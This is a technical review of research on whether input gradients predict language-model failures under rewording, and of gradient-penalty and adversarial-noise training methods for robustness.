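Single-word substitutions need far fewer runs because the alternatives are finite. A 20-word question with eight allowed synonyms per word has 160 single substitutions, and running the model on all of them gives their exact effects, even if a facade makes the gradients misleading. Testing all combinations would take about 10¹⁹ runs, so a gradient can still help choose which ones to try.

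## Do gradients predict failures under ordinary rewording?

A gradient-guided search can keep editing a text until the model fails. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), for example, GPT-4o rewrites the words that the gradient marks as most influential until a reward model reverses its preference. People who reword a question are rarely trying to make the model fail, so finding such a wording doesn't show how often an ordinary rewording causes an error, or which questions are at risk.

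A gradient could help forecast ordinary failures in two ways. Its norm might separate fragile questions from stable ones, but it is the same for every rewording of a question, so it can't separate harmful rewordings from harmless ones. The first-order estimate g · d does depend on the rewording, but computing it at the embeddings requires two texts with the same number of tokens, and most paraphrases change the length. One way to avoid this problem is to compare the model's internal vectors at the last position, which every prompt has.

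### How often rewording changes the answer

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how much accuracy models lose when the wording or layout of a question changes but the correct answer doesn't. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions and four groups of changes:

- **Word-level changes**, such as typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- **Padding**, which puts spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt.
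- **Added context**, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- **Paraphrases** written by GPT-4o.

The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six sets. A typical change in the group therefore lowers accuracy by less.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
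| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions lowered scores only slightly, except for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, so paraphrases written by people could lower scores more. The typo test added far more typos than most people make, since under the default settings every word has a 50 per cent chance of being misspelled. Even so, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, by only about 2 points. Reasoning step by step barely made the model more robust, reducing its average drop under the most damaging word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Anthropic and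 OpenAI have since released stronger models, which these results don't cover.

A small drop in accuracy can hide many changed answers, because some rewordings turn wrong answers into right ones. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance of the results. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

variance of Y = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question.

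The last term, the part that comes from rewording, made up about half of the total in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so random variation in the models' answers may account for some of it.

Rewording can account for a high share of the variance just because few questions are consistently too hard for the model. Suppose a model always answers eight of ten questions correctly, always answers one wrongly, and answers one correctly in half of its wordings. The total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and the part from rewording is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, or 20 per cent. If we drop the question that the model always gets wrong, the share rises to 53 per cent, although the model is no more sensitive to wording than before.

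In this example, a forecast would have to distinguish the one unstable question from the eight stable ones that the model always gets right. Predicting that nothing will fail would usually be correct but useless, so researchers tend to measure forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

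### Gradient norm times distance

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, by Liu and Chu, studies how gradients relate to rewording in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. For two prompts with the same meaning, they take the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability at one prompt. At each layer, they multiply the gradient's norm by the distance between the two prompts' internal vectors. The product isn't a true upper bound on the change in log-probability, because they drop the remainder of the first-order Taylor expansion.

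Liu and Chu compare the product, averaged over layers, with an existing measure called PromptSensiScore. To calculate this score, they put 500 questions from each of four datasets into 12 differently worded templates. For each question, they find the share of template pairs in which the model is right with one template and wrong with the other, and then average over questions. If nine templates give the right answer and three give a wrong one, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, and the question scores 0.41. A question scores 0 if the model gets it right with every template or wrong with every template.

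Within each family, models with a larger product tended to have a higher sensitivity score. This is weak evidence because each family has only two or three models. Llama 3.2 has two, and a line always fits two points exactly, so only the direction of its slope is informative. If each family's slope were as likely to be negative as positive, all four would still be positive one time in 16. The comparison is also between models, so it doesn't show which of a particular model's answers are fragile. Nor does it show whether using the gradient norm with the distance predicts sensitivity better than the distance alone.

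Another result in the paper counts against using the product as a forecast. Liu and Chu repeated the calculation for the log-probability of a random digit, which was never an answer option. The product was higher for digits than for the options, but the actual change between prompts was much smaller. Saturation probably explains part of this, because it shrinks the gradient for an answer the model is confident in but not for unlikely tokens. Liu and Chu conclude that their analysis holds for any next token, but if the product were a useful forecast, it should have been lower for digits.

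They then compare seven kinds of edit:

1. Replace one token in the first half of the template with a synonym.
2. Replace one token in the second half with a synonym.
3. Change a few tokens so that the rest of the template moves slightly out of alignment.
4. Reorder the template so that most of it is out of alignment.
5. Put typing errors into one to three words of the prompt.
6. Make one to three formatting slips, such as a doubled space or a stray comma.
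7. Have a language model replace one to three words with equivalents.

All seven edits start from the same prompt, so the gradient is identical for all of them and any difference comes from how far each edit moves the model's internal vectors. Typos usually moved the vectors furthest, followed by formatting slips and then paraphrases. Heavy reordering moved them further than light misalignment. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether synonyms or misalignment move them further. In the smaller Qwen1.5 models, synonyms had more effect in the second half of the template, while in the 4-billion-parameter version they had more effect in the first half.

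Ranking typos and paraphrases by distance gives the same order as the accuracy losses that Romanou and colleagues found. However, distance poorly predicts the damage from padding. Adding quotation marks and new lines around the prompt leaves every word of the question intact, yet in Llama 3.1 8B this padding did more than twice as much damage as word-level changes.

Liu and Chu also ran a model on one prompt, replaced its internal vector at a chosen layer with the vector from a second prompt, and ran the remaining layers. They then measured how far the output was from the model's normal output for the second prompt. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through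 to 0.73. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

They take this as confirmation that distance causes prompt sensitivity. But copying part of one run into another generally makes the two outputs more alike, and copying the final vector would make them identical. The test also doesn't involve the gradient. It does show that, by the later layers, a single vector carries much of the effect of the wording. The remaining difference must reach the answer through other positions in the prompt, because copying every position would have removed it.

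### A linear forecast in Qwen3-32B

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gradients against real failures, question by question. It used 500 MMLU questions and six published rewrites of each. Some rewrites add a distraction, and others rearrange the grammar, for instance to "It was X that ...". Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewrites, or 8 per cent. These failures came from 93 questions, nearly a quarter of the 399.

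The linear forecast uses the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt, halfway through the layers. Let m be the margin between the correct option and a wrong one on the original question, g the gradient of that margin with respect to the internal vector, and δ the change in the vector when the rewrite replaces the original. The forecast margin is m + g · δ. The risk score is

R = −(g · δ) / m,

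using whichever wrong option gives the largest value. A score above 1 means that the forecast margin is negative and the model should fail. If the margin is 4 and g · δ is −1, R is 0.25, and the forecast is that a quarter of the margin will disappear.

R had an AUROC of 0.683, while the original margin alone, which requires neither a gradient nor knowledge of the rewrite, reached 0.869. Since R already contains the margin, adding the gradient term made the ranking worse. The size of the forecast was even less accurate than the ranking. R exceeded 1 for none of the rewrites in five of the six groups and for 0.25 per cent in the other, so reading R above 1 as a predicted failure would have missed almost all of the 193 failures.

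Measuring what happens to the rewrite inside the model worked much better. Hu and colleagues combine three numbers:

- the margin on the original question;
- the displacement, which is the distance between the internal vectors of the original and the rewrite at one layer;
- the growth, which is the displacement a few layers later divided by the earlier displacement.

They standardise the three numbers and fit a weight to each with logistic regression. They then test the resulting score on questions and a type of rewrite not used in the fitting.

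| Score | AUROC, Qwen3-32B | AUROC, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement at half depth | 0.462 | – |
| Linear forecast at half depth | 0.683 | – |
| Margin on the original question | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Margin, displacement and growth | 0.953 | 0.910 |

Displacement measured halfway through Qwen predicted failures no better than guessing. The combined score became useful only in later layers, rising from 0.877 at layer 48 to 0.953 at layer 54 of 64. In Gemma, the best results came from layers 38 to 45 of 60. Hu and colleagues chose these layers using the same data they tested on, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

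We can compute the margin alone before anyone writes the new wording, but the combined score also requires running the rewrite through most of the model. For Qwen, that means 54 of 64 layers, and running the other ten would give us the actual answer. The combined score is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for avoiding extra runs. But a version of the score that predicted the late growth from earlier layers still reached 0.922, so some of the information is available sooner.

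Some of the rewrites may have changed the question. An AI-assisted check of 100 questions, using a strict standard, rejected every example from three of the six groups. Dropping the rejected rewrites hardly changed the combined score's AUROC, which was 0.953 on the rest. However, these questions overlapped with the fitting data.

### Which rewording fails

A fragile question can have both failed and successful rewrites. In Qwen, 92 questions had at least one of each, which gives 625 pairs of a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question. The original margin and gradient norm can't separate the two rewrites in a pair, because they are the same for both. Displacement ranked the failed rewrite higher in 68 per cent of the pairs, growth in 78 per cent, and the two together in 81 per cent.

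The direction of the displacement matters as well as its size. In 72 failed rewrites, Hu and colleagues moved the internal vector at layer 54 halfway back towards its value for the original question. This restored the correct answer in 51 per cent of cases and raised the margin by 2.15 on average. Random steps of the same length restored it in 3 per cent and raised the margin by 0.01. A score that multiplies a gradient norm by a distance, like the Cauchy–Schwarz ceiling, is the same for both kinds of step because their lengths are equal.

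Another experiment transferred part of the displacement's direction between a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question, while keeping the displacement's size and growth fixed. Giving a failed rewrite the direction from a successful one corrected the answer in 33 of 44 cases (75 per cent), compared with about 39 per cent for matched random changes. The reverse swap was stronger evidence, because it made 34 per cent of the successful rewrites fail, compared with about 1 per cent for the random changes. The three-number score therefore leaves out information that affects the answer. A gradient could in principle supply it, because g · δ depends on direction.

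Failures are harder to predict from wording alone because the effect of a rewrite can depend on the order of the answer options. On a second set of questions, Hu and colleagues presented the same rewrites with the options in four different orders. They kept only questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders before rewriting. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in just one order and none did so in all four. It is therefore misleading to call any of these wordings "harmful" without mentioning the order of the options, since each caused a failure only with some orders.

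### Tests on new questions

Hu and colleagues tested the combined score on ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions about short passages. They kept the weights fitted on MMLU and applied the score to 604 new rewrites. For Qwen, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.926, while the simple margin alone did surprisingly well at 0.956. The combined score also predicted an average failure rate of 10 per cent for Qwen, when the real rate was 2.5 per cent. For Gemma, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.934.

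Replacing the growth with the later displacement raised the figures to 0.978 and 0.969. Hu and colleagues made this change for Qwen after seeing the first result, which weakens the evidence, though they fixed the formula before testing it on Gemma. The differences could also easily change because only 15 rewrites failed in Qwen and 14 in Gemma. Moving a single Qwen failure from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by a fifteenth, or 0.067, which is more than twice the gap between the margin and the original score.

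A larger test favours the combined score. Hu and colleagues used it to search for risky rewrites of 241 new MMLU questions, without looking at Qwen's answers to those rewrites. A language model proposed rewrites, and the search kept the four with the highest scores for each question, then varied them in three further rounds. Qwen failed on 20.0 per cent of the final selection and on 2.5 per cent of rewrites that the score had marked as safe. The table gives the AUROC for the final selection and for all 4,335 rewrites whose answers they then checked.

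| Score | All checked rewrites | Final selection |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, displacement and growth | 0.905 | 0.886 |
| Displacement | 0.797 | 0.772 |
| Growth | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| Margin on the original question | 0.740 | 0.709 |
| Change in length | 0.535 | 0.531 |

The first column somewhat overstates the combined score's performance, because that score had itself selected many of the riskiest and safest rewrites. The final selection is a harder test because every rewrite in it scored high for its question, and the combined score was still clearly the best predictor there. The change in length predicted almost nothing. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) similarly finds that sentence length alone doesn't clearly separate paraphrases that cause wrong answers from harmless ones.

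### Gradients near the output

The poor result for the linear forecast applies to one position halfway through the model. Hu and colleagues later tested gradients at layer 54, using 601 ReClor rewrites. They measured how much Qwen's margin changed when they ran the whole rewritten question, and when they ran the original question but replaced only the last position's vector at layer 54 with the one from the rewrite. They then estimated the effect of that replacement from a single gradient and from gradients averaged along a straight path, as in integrated gradients. The table gives average absolute values, in units of the margin.

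| Quantity | Average size |
|---|---|
| Effect of the whole rewording | 1.145 |
| Effect of replacing the one vector | 0.900 |
| Error of the single-gradient estimate of the replacement | 0.175 |
| Error of the path-averaged estimate of the replacement | 0.130 |
| Difference between the whole rewording and the replacement | 0.394 |

The single gradient was fairly accurate, with an average error of about a fifth of the average effect. Averaging gradients along the path cut the error by a quarter. Completeness implies that this would have removed the error entirely in exact arithmetic. Some of the remaining error of 0.130 is probably due to rounding, because the experiment used a 16-bit number format that can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125.

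The larger problem is the 0.394 in the last row. A gradient can accurately predict the effect of changing one vector and still miss the rewording's effects through all the other positions. Improving the path cannot fix this, because the path ends at the replaced vector, not at the rewritten prompt.

Even so, the late-layer gradients ranked failures very well. On these rewrites, the margin had an AUROC of 0.954 and the three-number score 0.974. Adding the gradient estimate at layer 54 to the three-number score raised its AUROC to 1.000, and using layer 52 instead gave 0.999. Only 14 rewrites failed, so a perfect ranking is less impressive than it looks, but the 95 per cent interval for the improvement at layer 54 excluded zero (0.011 to 0.045). The method needs the correct answer, the original question and most of a run on the rewrite, so it can help diagnose known failures but can't warn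 a user about new ones.

Two differences could explain why gradients predicted failures at layer 54 but not halfway through the model. Fewer layers remain after layer 54, so there is less curvature for the linear estimate to miss. The last position has also had more layers in which to collect the effects of changed words elsewhere in the prompt. But the tests also used different datasets and combined the gradient with the margin in different ways, so we can't separate these possible causes.

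This uncertainty matters for gradients at the embeddings, which Hu and colleagues didn't test. An embedding gradient covers every position, whereas a single vector covers only one, but the linear estimate then has to hold through all 64 layers. Embedding gradients would probably do worse if curvature caused most of the failure halfway through the layers. They might do better if the missing positions caused it, at least for rewordings that keep the number of tokens the same.

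### Ranking questions by gradient size

We could test directly whether the gradient norm predicts these failures by computing the norm at the embeddings for many questions, rewording each question in ordinary ways, and checking whether the model fails more often on the questions with large norms. No published study of a large language model seems to have done this.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, come closest to testing this. They ranked texts by how robust GPT-2 should be to changes in them. The texts came from two datasets, SST-2, which consists of film-review sentences, and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They then used an automatic tool to make edits, such as synonym replacements, to the 1 per cent of texts ranked most robust and the 1 per cent ranked least robust. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations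 of each text before and after the edit, where 1 means no change in direction.

They ranked the texts in three ways, using the Jacobian, distances between the texts' embeddings, or their own method, SALMAN. SALMAN compares each text with its neighbours in the dataset. If a text and its neighbour are 2 apart in the first layer and 6 apart in the last, the ratio γ is 3. The text's score is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours. This resembles a gradient measured between real texts instead of over an infinitely small step.

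| Ranking | SST-2, most robust | SST-2, least robust | MNLI, most robust | MNLI, least robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.9953 | 0.9986 | 0.9918 | 0.9898 |
| Jacobian | 0.9964 | 0.9965 | 0.9942 | 0.9793 |
| SALMAN | 0.9981 | 0.9772 | 0.9995 | 0.9730 |

The Jacobian ranking failed on SST-2, where the texts it marked as fragile changed very slightly less than those it marked as robust. It worked on MNLI, with a gap of 0.015, but SALMAN's gap was 0.027. This suggests that derivatives carry some information about real edits and that comparisons between real texts carry more. These results don't show whether either ranking predicts wrong answers, because a representation can move a long way without changing the answer. GPT-2 is also small and old, so the results may not hold for newer models. SALMAN's formula also gives a text a high score if the model brings it closer to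 its neighbours, since a ratio of 1/3 counts the same as a ratio of 3. But a good classifier may be right to bring two reviews closer together when they express the same opinion.

Vision research has found a stronger correlation, but it is between models. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that image classifiers that resist deliberate attacks have input gradients about a hundred times smaller than those of ordinary classifiers with the same architecture. This doesn't imply that a single model fails on the inputs where its gradients are largest.

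The length of a question's embedding vector also correlates with how much the answers vary across differently worded prompts. Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 on three datasets in their study of chains of reasoning. However, they pooled several models, and typical embedding length differs between models. If one model has both longer embeddings and less stable answers, the pooled data will show a correlation even if embedding length predicts nothing within any single model.

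A direct test of the gradient norm would also have to separate its effect from that of the model's confidence. Many studies differentiate the log-probability of the answer, and that gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two options, confidence alone makes it about 355 times smaller at a margin of 8 than at a margin of 2. Unless the margin's own gradient varies by a similar amount between questions, ranking questions by the norm of the log-probability's gradient is nearly the same as ranking them by confidence. Such a ranking could predict failures well even if the gradient added nothing, since the margin alone reached an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen and 0.787 for Gemma. To show that the gradient helps, we would need to differentiate the margin and check whether dividing the margin by its gradient norm predicts failures better than the margin alone.

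### Trying real neighbours instead

Methods that sample actual rewordings avoid the linear estimate altogether, and they work with models that return only text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, begin with a definition much like a gradient, the change in output divided by the size of an infinitely small change to a token. Since no such change exists between tokens, they replace each token with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Their procedure is:

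1. Sample many responses to the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with a neighbour and sample many responses again.
3. Convert the responses into vectors that represent their meaning.
4. Check whether responses to the two prompts differ from each other more than responses to the same prompt do.
5. Average the result over several neighbours, and repeat for every token.

Step 4 is important because a model that samples its answers randomly gives varied responses even to identical prompts. If we compared only one response with another, that variation could look like an effect of the edit. Comparing meanings also prevents two phrasings of the same medical advice from counting as a change.

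For a prompt of 20 tokens, with five neighbours for each token and 20 responses to each altered prompt, the procedure takes about 2,000 responses, whereas one backward pass gives gradients for all 20 tokens. Rauba and colleagues mainly offer illustrative examples, such as a legal question where the response depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. They don't test whether sensitive prompts are more likely to get wrong answers. Replacing a token with one of its nearest neighbours may also change the meaning of the prompt, in which case a good model should respond differently.

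Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025), in *SMAB*, compared sensitivity with accuracy for whole datasets. They replaced words in a text with plausible alternatives from a language model and counted how often a classifier's answer changed. This gave each word in the dataset a sensitivity between 0 and 1. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the distribution of these sensitivities in one language was from that in English.

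Languages that differed more from English had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.75 for hate speech detection across eight languages and −0.91 for judging sentence pairs across five. Pandey and colleagues conclude that sensitivity can serve as a proxy for accuracy when there are no labelled answers. That could be useful for languages with little labelled data, but with only five or eight languages, the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. High sensitivity also isn't necessarily bad. A sentiment classifier should change its answer when "good" becomes "awful", and one that never changed its answer would have zero sensitivity and poor accuracy. The method detects an unusual pattern of sensitivity across a dataset but can't identify which individual answers are wrong.

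In a much larger study, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen-plus 12,000 instructions in 11 wordings each and had another model grade every response from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average grade had a smaller spread between wordings, and a straight line explained 70 per cent of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of it could arise because the average and the spread are calculated from the same grades. If all 11 responses get 95, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them drops to 40, the average falls to 90 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. Some of the rewrites also deliberately added ambiguity or irrelevant material, so a lower grade needn't mean that the model reacted badly to a change of style.

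An average grade is a forecast only if we calculate it from some wordings and test it on others. The same applies to a count of failures, and rare failures take many samples to detect. If a question fails in 8 per cent of its wordings, ten random wordings will all succeed 43 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent level, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, and 30 successes with a rate of almost 10 per cent. These limits hold for any model, however strongly it curves between wordings, provided that the sampled wordings resemble the ones people will actually use.

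## Training models to have smaller input gradients

If large input gradients and failures tend to occur together, a third factor such as low confidence may cause both. Training a model to have smaller gradients is a stronger test because it changes the gradients themselves. If large gradients make a model fragile, this training should make it fail less often when the text changes. The test is imperfect because training also changes the model's confidence and the features it relies on.

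### Why worst-case noise acts as a gradient penalty

The most common way to shrink gradients is to add noise to the embeddings during training. For each training text, we find the small step d that raises the loss most, then train the model to give the right answer anyway. If g is the gradient of the loss, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a tiny step of length ε can raise the loss by at most about ε‖g‖. The loss on the noisy input is therefore about

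loss(x) + ε‖g‖,

and lowering it means lowering the ordinary loss and the gradient norm together. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove this for a general choice of norm. If we train on the average of the clean and noisy losses, the weight of the penalty is ε/2. If the limit applies to each entry of the noise separately, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

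Random noise has no such effect to first order, because it is as likely to point against the gradient as along it. The term g · d therefore averages to zero, and only curvature terms remain.

Training with noise no longer matches the gradient penalty when the steps are larger. In the earlier saturation example, the loss rises by 2.13, so training on the noisy input would push the model to improve, but the first-order penalty is only 0.003.

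A model can also reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. Suppose the margin is 4 and its gradient has norm 1, so the loss gradient has norm 0.018. Doubling all the logits raises the margin to 8 and its gradient norm to 2, but the norm of the loss gradient falls to 0.0007. The penalty shrinks by a factor of about 27, but the model still gives the same answer to every input.

In image classifiers, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability to small worst-case changes closely followed the average gradient norm. Penalising the norm also helped against attacks that take many steps. However, the norms differed greatly between training and test images, which suggests that reducing gradients around training examples may not reduce them around new ones.

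### The explicit penalty and its cost

We can also add the penalty directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, minimise

loss(x) + λ‖g‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when Drucker and LeCun called it double backpropagation. The name describes the cost. Computing g takes one backward pass, and finding out how each weight affects ‖g‖² takes another backward pass through the first one. Training on one-step noise avoids these second derivatives, but it needs an extra forward and backward pass for the noisy input.

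In *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016) trained a small convolutional network with an explicit penalty to classify short texts, mostly by sentiment. They tested it by masking up to 30 per cent of the words. With 30 per cent masked, the penalty raised accuracy from 76.5 to 77.0 per cent on film reviews and from 77.9 to 79.6 per cent on product reviews. These are the best results from four penalty strengths. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy on film reviews, with and without masking. Training took 35 to 40 minutes with the penalty and about 30 without it.

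This is a weak test of input gradients, because the penalty applied to the gradient at the network's last hidden layer. Only one linear layer and the softmax come after it, so the penalty did little to control how word changes affect the earlier layers. The short training time is also a poor guide to how long it would take to train a deep transformer with a penalty on its embedding gradients. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a thesis-length review, describes such penalties as usually needing less computation than training on attacks, but sometimes being less effective against targeted ones.

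### Embedding noise in text classifiers

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied worst-case noise to text by adding it to the word embeddings of an LSTM. They first rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because the model could otherwise make noise of a fixed length insignificant by learning very long embeddings.

They also used virtual adversarial training, a version that needs no labels. They searched for the noise that most changes the model's predicted distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gradient of that divergence is zero at the original text, so they computed it a small random step away.

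| Training on IMDB film reviews | Test error |
|---|---|
| No noise | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Worst-case noise, labelled reviews | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 5.91% |

Worst-case noise helped more than random noise in both comparisons, as the first-order argument predicts. Training with it also changed the embeddings, moving "bad" from the third-closest word to "good" to the 19th-closest. The two had presumably been close because they appear in similar sentences. But both comparisons measured error rates on unedited reviews, and Miyato and colleagues state that they don't intend the method as a defence, since the noisy embeddings don't correspond to any word.

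Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, extended the approach to transformers and several steps of noise:

1. Add a little random noise to the embeddings.
2. Run the model forward and backward. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the noise and the weights.
3. Store the weight gradient and move the noise in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within the allowed distance.
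4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K rounds, then update the weights using the average of the stored gradients.

Each update takes K forward and backward passes instead of one. FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains on text are surprising because in image classification this kind of training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, by as much as 15 per cent on one large dataset according to Zhu and colleagues.

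They also searched for the worst noise around texts that all the models classified correctly. The table gives the median rise in loss on three GLUE tasks.

| Training of RoBERTa-large | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00051 | 0.00061 | 0.0102 |
| Standard multi-step noise | 0.00047 | 0.01282 | 0.0057 |
| FreeLB | 0.00030 | 0.00014 | 0.0036 |

On CoLA and MRPC, FreeLB gave a higher loss on the clean texts than ordinary training did, so greater confidence doesn't explain its results. Instead, the model seems to have become flatter around these texts. But training with standard multi-step noise made the rise in loss on CoLA about 20 times larger, so training on noise doesn't reliably flatten a model.

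Zhu and colleagues describe their noise as strictly stronger than edits to the text because it can move embeddings in ways that no edit can. This is true only for edits that stay within the distance allowed for the noise, and swapping a token can easily exceed that distance. They did not test FreeLB against edited texts.

Later work often combines noise with a consistency penalty, which discourages the model from giving different predictions for the clean and altered inputs. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) gives SMART (2020) and FreeLB as representative examples. According to the paper, such methods improve average robustness but usually treat a generated answer as a single unit, although some parts may be much less stable than others. The noise may not always justify the extra computation. In a competition on logical reasoning, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*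 (2026) reports a score of 57.53 both for a system with FreeLB and for one with a consistency penalty that takes less computation. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

### Embedding noise against real character flips

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared embedding noise with real edits by training their character-level news classifier in four ways, then attacking each version with HotFlip.

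| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Worst-case embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Gradient-chosen character flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training with embedding noise, which flattens the classifier around its training texts, reduced the attack's success by 10.7 percentage points. Training on real edits, in this case gradient-chosen flips, reduced it by 28.8 points, almost three times as much.

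The gap fits the distinction between small steps and whole tokens, because noise exposes the classifier only to points near the original embeddings, while a flip replaces a character's embedding with another character's. The flips also had to be damaging, since random character changes reduced the attack's success by only 2.5 points.

Part of the last version's advantage probably comes from training on the same kind of edit that the attack used, chosen with the same gradients. The advantage could therefore be smaller against synonyms or paraphrases. The training flips were cruder than the attack's. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the characters at once after a single backward pass, while the attack recomputed the gradient after each edit. They give this as the main reason the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of texts.

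### Limits on attention and whole networks

Other methods control sensitivity inside the model. Yudin and colleagues turned the softmax term of their bound on attention heads into a penalty called JaSMin. It pushes each head's attention either towards a single position or towards an even spread over many.

JaSMin was tested only on image transformers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, JaSMin raised accuracy under a four-step gradient attack from 13.1 to 18.9 per cent. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.1 to 88.8 per cent. With a smaller attack budget, accuracy rose from 27.5 to 32.6 per cent under the gradient attack, but only from 2.1 to 3.6 per cent under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. A gentler version kept clean accuracy at 91.1 per cent, but it doesn't work directly in models where each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most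 chatbots.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limit how much the whole network's output can change relative to a change in its input. After every update, they restrict how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. They also remove layer normalisation, shrink the attention scores and replace the usual sum of a block's input and output with a weighted average. The resulting limit, called a Lipschitz bound, holds for every input the model can receive.

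The table shows how often models with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text correctly.

| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4% |
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify any token swap, and the model with a useful bound lost nearly half its accuracy. The model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound also trained on four times as much text as the unrestricted model. Its true sensitivity is probably far below the bound, since its largest internal value on a big batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model. Newhouse and colleagues got better results on a much smaller task, where a transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was also lower than the baseline's, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

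The robustness test used only a simple image network. One version had a sensitivity bound of 15.2 and another had a bound of about 7,600, and both had 45 per cent accuracy on clean images. As the attacks grew stronger, accuracy fell more slowly in the version with the lower bound. This supports the idea that lower sensitivity improves robustness, but it doesn't show that the language models are more robust to rewording.

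LipsLev, a 2024 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, makes the limit apply to real text edits by measuring distance as the number of characters replaced, inserted or deleted. As Luo and colleagues explain, it divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, so one edit can change the margin by at most 1. A margin of 2.5 therefore guarantees the same answer after any two edits, including the insertions and deletions that earlier certificates don't cover. So far the method applies to convolutional text classifiers, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls it a first step for language.

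### Training on the gradients themselves

*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) trains a model to make its input gradients informative about the input tokens instead of small. The model first predicts the next tokens, and a backward pass gives the loss gradient at each input embedding. Each gradient then goes through the table that normally turns the model's final vector into token scores, to predict which token was at that position. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus twice the error on this second prediction.

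Gabrielli and colleagues tested several variants on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, trained on simple children's stories. They attacked the models with GCG, which uses gradients to search for a nonsensical opening that makes a given continuation more likely than the real opening does. GCG succeeded in 95.9 per cent of cases against the ordinary model and 82.8 per cent against the variant that was best at reconstructing missing text. That variant's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose only from 4.83 to 5.08.

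This variant may work partly by shrinking the gradients. It identifies each token from the embedding minus the gradient, and during training that embedding belongs to the correct token. A gradient close to zero would leave the embedding almost unchanged and make the token easy to identify. Gabrielli and colleagues don't report the gradient norms, which would help settle this.

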